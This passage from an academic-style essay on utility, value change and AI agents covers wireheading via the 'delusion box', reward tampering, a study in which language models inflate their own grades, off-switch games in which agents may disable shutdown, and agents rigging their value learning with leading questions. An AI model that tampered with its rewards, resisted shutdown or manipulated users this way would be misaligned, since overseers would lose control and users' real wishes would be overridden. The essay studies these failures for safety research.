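so she should have the child, although she would now rather travel. If her present self had a weight of 0.7 and her future self had 0.2, the totals would be 5.3 and 5.7, and she should keep traveling.

Pettigrew allows people a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. He thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to selves that share more of one's memories and values, and some weight to past selves because of the sacrifices they made. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune, fears that it will change him, and asks his wife to think of him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. Someone like that would give his rich future self very little weight.

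A serious difficulty is that the utilities of different selves may have no common unit, just as the utilities of different people have none. Doubling both scores in Rosa's bottom row would leave her future selves' preferences unchanged, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, it would change the totals to 7.1 for having a child and 6.7 for traveling, reversing the recommendation. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open. It also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem is how to see them as oneself.

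The weighted average will probably change over Rosa's life, so treating it as her real utility function is unlikely to save the view that utility is fixed. If she gives the most weight to her present self and to selves that resemble it, the weights will shift once she is a parent, and her old love of travel will count for less.

### Why conditionalization is silent about new possibilities

Paul's examples involve unusual experiences, but a conversation or a book can also introduce people to possibilities they had never thought of. As Demski pointed out, an agent can always add another fact to its model of the world.

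Suppose the agent in the medical example has only ever considered strains 1 and 2, and a doctor mentions a strain 3. Conditionalization calculates new credences from old ones, and the agent has no old credence in strain 3. Having no credence is different from having a credence of 0, which conditionalization could never raise.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, calls this case an *expansion*, because the new possibility lies outside the old ones. A *refinement* divides an old possibility into several, as when the agent learns that strain 2 has two subtypes. Under a proposed rule called Reverse Bayesianism, the old credences should keep the same ratios to each other. If the agent gives strain 3 a credence of 0.1, it should lower strain 1 from 0.6 to 0.54 and strain 2 from 0.4 to 0.36. The rule does not determine what credence strain 3 should get.

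Pettigrew argues that even this rule is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, and you give a credence of a third each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two quite different kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of a quarter. Your credence that Jan is a liberal would then be twice your credence that she is a conservative, although they were equal before.

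Anna Mahtani gives another counterexample. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and is certainly one of them, so your credence that a tenant is singing is one half. Then it occurs to you that Bob might share the flat with another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had to stay equally likely, you would have to be certain that the singer was not the other tenant.

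Pettigrew then examines what six arguments for conditionalization imply about growing awareness. Two of them place no constraint on the agent's new credences. Another two require its old credences to be a weighted average of the ones it might adopt, but this rules out very little. An agent with a credence of 0.5 could plan, for no reason, to move to 0.9 after one discovery and to 0.1 after another. The agent also can't consciously make such a plan, because thinking about a specific possibility already makes the agent aware of it. The last two arguments require the agent to keep its old credences when it refines a possibility, which would forbid the sensible response to Jan, and they place no constraint on expansions.

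He concludes that an agent has to follow its old credences only while it still sees the world through them. Illness, bereavement or political upheaval can make someone stand back from their beliefs and start again. Learning of a new possibility can do the same, usually on a smaller scale. For example, discovering a new kind of liberal may make you rethink Jan's politics, but it won't change your opinion about how many white rhinos are left. New evidence can also do this, but less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it.

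Pettigrew's paper is about credences, but utilities have the same gap. Suppose the agent learns that some patients survive with a lasting weakness. Its utility function assigns 1 to recovery and 0 to non-recovery, and has no number for this outcome. The agent might settle on 0.75, but 0.2 or 0.9 would fit the old scores equally well. It may be able to work out the number from more basic preferences about its friend's comfort and independence, but if it has none, it needs a new basic preference.

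The agent still prefers full recovery to no recovery, and its utility function now covers one more outcome. So the standard view is consistent with growing awareness if it holds only that learning never *reverses* a basic preference, but not if it also holds that an agent's original utility function and the evidence together determine everything the agent will ever prefer.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

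A harder problem arises when the agent replaces its old outcomes instead of adding to them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an artificial agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its utility function no longer assigns a value to any state of the world.

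De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model with a mixture of states in the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the mixture:

U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here φ(o | s) is the weight that new state s gives to old state o. Suppose the agent in the medical example starts with a model in which its friend either has recovered (utility 1) or has not (utility 0). It then adopts a better, three-state theory of the disease.

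| New state | Weight on "recovered" | Weight on "not recovered" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of the disease | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant disease | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active disease | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights come from comparing how the two models behave. In each model, an action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state makes certain observations likely. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of state-change probabilities for some action in the old and new models, φ the map from new states to old ones, and ψ a map back. De Blanc looks for maps that make ψT₀φ close to T₁ and φT₁ψ close to T₀. If ψT₀φ is close to T₁, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the action's effect there, translate the answer back, and get nearly the same result as if it had used the new model throughout. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc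 adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all these comparisons and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

He tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

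The test is easy because the agent can see when it is at the end it wants to reach. If it had instead wanted to stand on the old third square, de Blanc's weights would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. That is right if the agent wanted to be one step from the right-hand end, but if it wanted to be two steps from the left-hand end, it should prefer the middle square. The old utility function doesn't record which of these it wanted, so there is no way to work it out from that function alone.

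De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, and its search can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts.

It is also unclear whether the method translates the agent's utility function or changes it. If the agent thought closer inspection would show a patient with dormant disease to be either fully recovered or not recovered, with even odds, then 0.5 would be an ordinary expected utility. But in the new model, dormant disease is a separate state with nothing more to discover. A utility of 0.5 therefore means the agent is indifferent between dormant disease for certain and an even gamble between no trace of the disease and active disease, which is a preference it did not have before.

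"Translation" describes the top and bottom rows of the table well, because each new state there has a clear counterpart and the agent ranks them as before. The middle row is more like a new basic preference. It doesn't contradict any old one, because the old model couldn't express the comparison. But a weight of 0.8 on "recovered" would have given dormant disease a utility of 0.8, and the agent's old preferences don't favor either number. The similarity between the two models determines the utility, and that similarity may have nothing to do with why the agent cared about its friend's recovery.

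The method also assigns utilities when the new model contains nothing like what the agent wanted. Someone who has spent their life trying to please a god might stop believing that any god exists. A program could still find the closest match between the person's old model of the world and the new one, and calculate a utility for every new state. The person might reasonably say that none of those states is what they wanted, and that they now have to decide what to care about.

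## Whether utility depends on the world or on observations: agents that can falsify what they see

The agent in the medical example refuses the belief pill because its utility function depends on its friend's health. A designer might instead make utility depend on the agent's observations, which are its only source of information about the friend. Suppose the agent follows its friend's progress through a hospital app. One utility function gives 1 if the friend recovers, and another gives 1 if the app shows the word "recovered". While the app is accurate, both functions give treatment A an expected utility of 0.62. If the agent can edit what the app shows, then editing it instead of treating the friend has an expected utility of 0.1 under the first function and 1 under the second.

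An agent that cares only about what the app shows can edit the app without fooling itself. The belief pill would make it certain that its friend had recovered, but after editing the app it can still think its friend has only a 0.1 chance of recovery. That belief doesn't stop it from editing the app, because its utility doesn't depend on the friend's health.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imagined device called a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged and the agent does not know about it, but the agent can discover it by exploring.

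Ring and Orseau compared four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for asking what an ideal reasoner would do with a given utility function.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
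| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be its credence that it does, and let r be the average reward it would get honestly in a world with a box. If the agent tries to use the box, its expected reward at each step is at least P, because it gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it doesn't. If it works honestly, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

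P > P × r + (1 − P) × 1

which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once its credence passes 2/3. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. It is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so enough evidence of the box will always take the agent past it.

The agent may switch at a lower credence, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in a world without a box. If honest work earned 0.5 in either world, and trying to use a missing box earned nothing, the agent would switch at a credence of 0.5.

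The goal-seeking agent is a more surprising case because its utility function checks only whether the right observations have arrived, even though it sounds like an agent with a goal in the world. Each step of delay also halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is to see "recovered" on the app. The box could display this after one step, while honest treatment would take four. The box is then worth at least P × 1/2 and the treatment is worth 1/16, so the agent uses the box once its credence P is greater than 1/8. If treatment took eight steps, the threshold would fall to 1/128, so the agent needs less evidence to choose the box when the real task takes longer.

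The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a stream of identical observations is much easier to predict than the world. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers real observations because it learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau describe their reasoning as arguments rather than rigorous proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows how its environment works. Curiosity is also a narrow motive that would not lead an agent to cure anyone.

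Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent with a delusion box would be harmless. They compare using the box to taking drugs, except that the reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still see everything else accurately. They then consider a world that can alter or delete the agent's program. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can lose that reward only if its program is altered or deleted, so under some simplifying assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations with false ones, which makes it harder to watch for danger, so it might seek safety before using the box, perhaps by hiding or by eliminating threats.

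### Scoring a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a remedy that computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, and then scores what the model implies about the world. Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He was therefore scoring his mental model of the dogs. Watching a film doesn't disturb this model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

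In a simplified form, the utility of a history h is

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) × u(h, z)

where z is a possible course of hidden events and P(z | h) is how likely the model makes it, given everything the agent has done and seen. The history has to include the agent's actions. If the agent edits the app, the edit is part of h, so the word "recovered" on the screen no longer counts as evidence. The probability of recovery stays at 0.1, and so does the utility. Like the robot that collects stamps, this agent uses its own information to estimate something outside itself.

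Hibbard tested the idea on two tiny worlds. In one of them, a hidden switch stays in the same position for three steps out of four and is reset at random on the fourth. The agent can see the switch unless it chooses to overwrite its own observations, and it gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. An agent that keeps watching can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is

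0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

An agent that overwrites its observations has to guess blindly and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves them alone.

This works only if the agent has learned that the switch is separate from its observations. In Hibbard's example, the agent learns this by experimenting during a training period. It overwrites the signal for a step or two, stops, and sees the old position come back. Since the signal had changed, something else must have stored the position.

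The gain of 0.375 from watching is a value of information in Good's sense, so it can disappear. Hibbard notes that if the world contains no randomness and the agent has learned exactly how it works, the agent has no reason to keep watching. It would then be indifferent to the delusion box, just as the agent in the medical example is indifferent to the belief pill once nobody can do anything more for its friend. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about agents in general.

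### Sensors are part of the world too

One might conclude that an agent will not deceive itself as long as its utility function scores the state of the world. That isn't quite right, because "the app shows 'recovered'" also describes a state of the world. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and Hutter (2016), gives a more exact condition. (The main part of the paper is about agents that have to learn their utility function.)

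Everitt and Hutter divide each state of the world into two parts. The delusion, d, is whatever the agent has done to its incoming signal, and the inner state, š, is everything else. They call a utility function *inner-state-based* if changing d alone never changes the utility. For an agent with such a function, the expected utility of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_š P(š | a) × u(š)

The proof only requires adding up the probabilities of all the delusions that could accompany each inner state. Since d no longer appears in the formula, tampering with the signal can matter only through its effect on the rest of the world. In the medical example, treating the friend is worth 0.62 whether or not the agent also edits the app, and editing the app instead of treating the friend is worth 0.1.

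Everitt and Hutter also show that a utility function defined on the world's state can fail the condition. Suppose utility equals the reading on the agent's reward sensor. The sensor is a physical object, so this utility depends on the world, but it is highest when the sensor is stuck at its maximum. To avoid deceiving itself, an agent therefore needs a utility function that ignores the state of its own sensors, except where that state affects something else it cares about.

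The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but not that it has a reason to avoid doing so. An agent that acts repeatedly often has the reason Hibbard described, which is that it needs accurate observations for later decisions. Everitt and Hutter's agent lacks this reason because it acts only once. They think it would still rarely tamper with its observations by accident, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

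An approximate version of the theorem covers agents that care slightly about what they see. If tampering never changes the utility of an inner state by more than ε, an action's expected utility is within ε of what it would be if the agent ignored its sensors. For example, if a reassuring message on the app can add at most 0.05 to utility, treating the friend has an expected utility of at least 0.57 and editing the app instead has at most 0.15, so the agent still gives the treatment.

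### Finding the right thing in the model

These results assume that the utility function already refers to the right part of the agent's model. If the agent learns its own model, the designer can't point to that part, because the model doesn't exist when the designer writes the utility function. Hibbard suggests that the designer could write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent would later match to something in its model. The description might match nothing, or more than one thing. If the app and the friend's health have always agreed, a crude model might represent both with a single variable, and the agent couldn't distinguish curing its friend from changing the display.

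The difficulty is greater if people can't interpret the model, which may be the case with the neural networks Everitt and Hutter mention. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a simple example. One model might store 90% confidence in a claim as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If a utility function uses the first number as the chance that the friend has recovered, and further training switches the agent from one format to the other, the agent will start trying to keep its friend ill. Neither its beliefs about the friend nor its utility function would have changed.

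An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to keep its model from changing, possibly by refusing to learn. Designers can remove that reason by making the agent plan as if it will always use its current model. But they still need a utility function that interprets the model correctly. Otherwise the agent might seek belief states that the function wrongly scores as success.

The model can also be wrong about the world or omit what matters. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent on a grid that should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent can also add fake diamonds to its own view, and they stay there wherever it looks, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees in the goal area will cover its view with fakes.

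Rewards based on the agent's beliefs can prevent this, because the agent starts with an unobstructed view and can restore it later. Its model has to track the real diamonds to predict what the agent would see then. If the fakes were permanent, a model trained only to predict future observations would not need to track the real diamonds. Hibbard's remedy is therefore weakest against tampering that nobody can undo, unless something besides prediction makes the model track the world.

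### Would a capable machine refrain?

By the early 2010s, many researchers believed that a sufficiently intelligent agent would choose not to tamper with its own rewards or sensors. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reviewed their arguments and concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything that went well. Lenat responded by putting the rating code where Eurisko couldn't change it. Yampolskiy expects this kind of barrier to work for simple systems but not for a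 superintelligent one, which could probably find a way around it.

Eurisko did not predict the consequences of its changes as Hibbard's agent does, so it is weak evidence about agents that do. Yampolskiy's main argument against those agents is that nobody can predict consequences perfectly. Gandhi can refuse the pill that would make him want to kill people because he knows what it does, but a real agent that finds a pill does not know what it will do. Yampolskiy imagines a machine that judges changes to its own reward function correctly 99% of the time. Because the machine makes trillions of decisions a second, he thinks it would go astray almost as soon as it started running.

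This argument exaggerates the danger, because very few of a machine's decisions have to be about modifying itself. A machine that knows it makes mistakes can also allow for them. Suppose an unfamiliar pill would probably steady the agent's hands and raise its friend's chance of recovery from 0.62 to 0.624, but has a 1% chance of making the agent stop caring, which would lower the chance of recovery to 0.1. The expected chance with the pill is 0.99 × 0.624 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.619. That is below the 0.62 without it, so the agent should not take the pill. But the risk builds up with repeated changes. If each of 100 changes has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37%. The argument is therefore serious for machines that rewrite themselves often, especially if they underestimate their own error rate.

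Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realize that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easier ones. Eurisko did something similar when it began to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. But Yampolskiy assumes that the agent has this further aim, much as the philosophers in the stamp story assumed that the robot must really be after its counter. The argument is more convincing for agents with no clear goal, and Yampolskiy uses the lack of a clear goal to explain why some people take drugs.

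### Language models that grade their own work

Modern training methods sometimes ask language models to judge their own answers. In a study first released in November 2025, Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when those judgments determine the reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

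- In the control condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. With self-grading, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. In the honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

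The honest and self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so the difference between them shows the effect of tying the reward to the grade. For summaries, that difference is about 0.37. The other 0.55 is overconfidence that appeared even when the grade did not affect the reward.

These results are closest to those for Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which receives its reward as part of an observation that it can rewrite. Africa and Ting prove a matching result for an ideal agent. If the agent can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r, it forgoes at least 1 − r in each round of honest work, or at least 0.8 when r = 0.2.

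But nobody gave either language model an explicit utility function. The training method makes outputs that earned more reward more likely. A model can learn to print high grades without predicting its reward, wanting it or noticing that its summaries are poor. The experiment shows that training on a signal the model controls can produce the same behavior as the reward-seeking agent, but it doesn't show that the model reasons as that agent does.

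The low scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Ring and Orseau's agent gives up an honest reward to use the box, but the self-grading condition had no honest reward to give up, since a good summary earned nothing unless the model graded it highly. Llama had no incentive to improve at the task, so its failure to do so is not surprising. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but Mistral may already have been able to do single-digit arithmetic.

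They also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them. Hibbard's remedy would not prevent this, because an agent whose utility depends on the world may still have a good reason to falsify someone else's observations, even though it has little reason to falsify its own.

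## Agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

Hibbard's remedy requires a utility function that refers to the right things, and designers may not be able to write one. They could instead use *value learning*, in which an agent starts out unsure what it should value and learns this from evidence. This is a middle position on whether learning can change values, because the utilities the agent works with change as it learns, but the rule for how evidence affects them does not.

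Daniel Dewey proposed such a rule in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As the LessWrong entry *value learning* explains, the agent considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. It chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_h P(h | e, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here e is everything the agent has done and seen so far, and h is a complete history of what it will have done and seen by the end. The inner sum scores each history by a weighted average of the candidate utility functions. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* points out that the weights are those that would hold if that history occurred, not the agent's present ones.

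Suppose a household assistant has two candidate utility functions, "the user wants tea" with credence 0.6 and "the user wants coffee" with credence 0.4. Each gives 1 if the user gets the drink it names and 0 otherwise. Asking the user is a slight nuisance, which lowers utility by 0.1 under both.

| Complete history | Score |
|---|---|
| Serves tea without asking | 0.6 |
| Serves coffee without asking | 0.4 |
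| Asks, hears "tea", serves tea | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "coffee", serves coffee | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "coffee", serves tea | −0.1 |

The assistant can expect 0.9 if it asks and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it asks. If the user says "coffee", the utility of serving tea falls from 0.6 to 0 (leaving out the nuisance), and the assistant prefers to serve coffee. Every score in the table stays the same, and so does the assistant's overall criterion. The assistant has changed what it wants to do by learning what to value, much like someone whose desires are beliefs about what is good.

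If the assistant could not learn more, its uncertainty would not affect its behavior. It would act exactly like an agent with a single utility function that gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4.

Averaging candidate utility functions also requires a common unit, as does Pettigrew's weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. If the coffee function assigned 2 to coffee instead of 1, an assistant that couldn't ask would serve coffee, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6.

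### Learning what another person wants

An assistant could learn a user's utility function by watching what the user does and working out which function would make those actions sensible. AI researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with it. A robot that copied the utility function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would want coffee itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot little about where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot overheats.

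"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what the reward function is. The robot always aims to maximize that reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the function is, so the human has a reason to teach it.

In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is somewhere above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth only 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of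 each, which are worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

### Why an uncertain agent may accept correction

An agent that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

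Suppose the household assistant is considering throwing away a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the user wants them gone, which would make the action worth 10, and a 0.3 chance that the user treasures them, which would make it worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off has an expected utility of 0. If it proposes the action and waits, a user who knows what they want will allow it only if it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The assistant therefore does not disable its off switch. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, this is Good's theorem again, because the user's decision is free information about whether the action is good.

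The argument works only if the user's decision about switching the assistant off is evidence of whether the user treasures the letters. A lightning strike that switched the assistant off would be equally likely either way, so the assistant would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

#### When the reason fades

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that the user treasures the letters, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. If it is certain that the user wants them gone, the advantage is zero.

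An advantage that small disappears if the user sometimes makes mistakes. Let p be the assistant's credence that throwing the letters away would be bad, and let e be the chance that the user makes the wrong decision either way. Then

Waiting = 10 × (1 − p)(1 − e) − 10 × pe = 10 × (1 − p − e)

Acting = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 × (1 − 2p)

so waiting is better than acting only if p is greater than e. In other words, the assistant defers only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the user is. Sometimes this is what designers want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a large red off switch.

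But p and e are the assistant's own estimates, and they can be wrong. Suppose p is 0.3 and the assistant thinks the user makes mistakes 40% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. It will calculate that waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 4, and throw the letters away, even though waiting was really worth 6.5. The estimate of p can also be too low because the right utility function isn't among the candidates. If every candidate treats old paper as clutter, p is 0, and conditionalization can never raise it, however much the user protests.

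Making the assistant as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty made their robot more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model is limited because the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the human's wishes. If the assistant could learn the same thing from the user's diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

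Later work has found more exceptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system may avoid shutdown if it knows something the human doesn't, even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, if the assistant has noticed that the letters are covered in mold, it may expect the user to make the wrong choice. Giving the human more information, or the system less, can even make the system less willing to defer.

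*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, like the cautious agents that turn down free information about their lottery tickets, or it might doubt that deferring would teach it what people actually prefer.

Some researchers therefore propose supplementing uncertainty or replacing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining it with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time, and proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down at any given time. It would accept shutdown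 even if it were certain of its goal, so growing confidence about that goal would not be a problem.

### Choosing the evidence about one's own values

An agent whose goal is its friend's recovery has no incentive to take the belief pill, because believing the friend has recovered doesn't cause the recovery. A value learner's score, by contrast, depends partly on what it believes about its goal, so it may gain by influencing that belief.

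Suppose the assistant has good tea but only instant coffee, which is worth 0.5 to a user who wants coffee. If asking doesn't lower the score, an honest question has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The assistant could instead ask, "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", and this user is too polite to say no. If the assistant's rule treats any "yes" as proof that the user wants tea, the leading question has an expected score of 1, so the assistant will ask it. If the rule takes account of how the assistant asked, the credence in tea stays at 0.6 after the "yes". Serving tea then has an expected score of 0.6, so the assistant does better with the honest question.

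*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem with a deliberately absurd example. An agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is good. By Dewey's formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while not asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because the agent would then cause three deaths.

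Armstrong points out that a small error in the formula reverses this result. If the agent scores every history with its present credences, the cake it would bake after one answer is worth only 0.5, and the deaths it would cause after the other are worth 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing the deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which refuses a new goal, it resists learning because it judges its future actions by its present values.

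The correct formula can also fail. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cakes are good", but it updates its credences only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 0.5, and it can score 1.5 by causing three deaths. It therefore avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask, and would even have given up some of its score to do so.

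Armstrong's remedy applies Skyrms's averaging rule to claims about value. He calls the result *conservation of expected ethics*: the agent's average future credence that a utility function is correct must equal its present credence, whatever the agent does. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move its credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but it can't expect its own actions to push the credence in a particular direction.

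Even this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of an easy option or one of a hard option, and will find out which is which before it acts. It gives each option a 0.5 chance of being the good one, so it plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks for advice, a reliable source will tell it, "The good one is the hard one." It would then make the hard one and score 1, so it avoids asking. This doesn't break the rule, because its average credence that cakes are good is 0.5 whether or not it asks. Like the chaplain's remark in Lewis's argument, the advice mixes a fact with a value. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as "deaths are the easy option". An agent that met this condition would already expect the good option to be the hard one, and would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

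Armstrong doubts that designers can easily build such an agent, and offers a cruder alternative that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to v, it receives a constant that cancels the expected gain or loss:

new utility = v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it doesn't switch)

Suppose the agent expects to score 10 under u if it keeps u, and 4 under v if it switches. The constant added to v is then 6, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. The disadvantage is that it also has no reason to prepare for the switch. An assistant that values only tea would throw away all the coffee for a slightly better cup of tea, even if it knew it was about to start valuing coffee.

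### Learning that an agent can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into two general conditions. They imagine a child who can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who values banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who values medicine, so it is easier to score well as a banker.

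- If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor", it can choose its values by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is *riggable*.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". The process is *unriggable*, which means that nothing the child does changes the average of the reward functions it might learn.
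- If the parents certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is *uninfluenceable*.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R after a history h has the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can affect which environment it believes it is in, but not which reward function goes with each environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that conditionalizes can't expect to shift its credences about the environment in a chosen direction.

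An agent with a riggable process may do something that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice.

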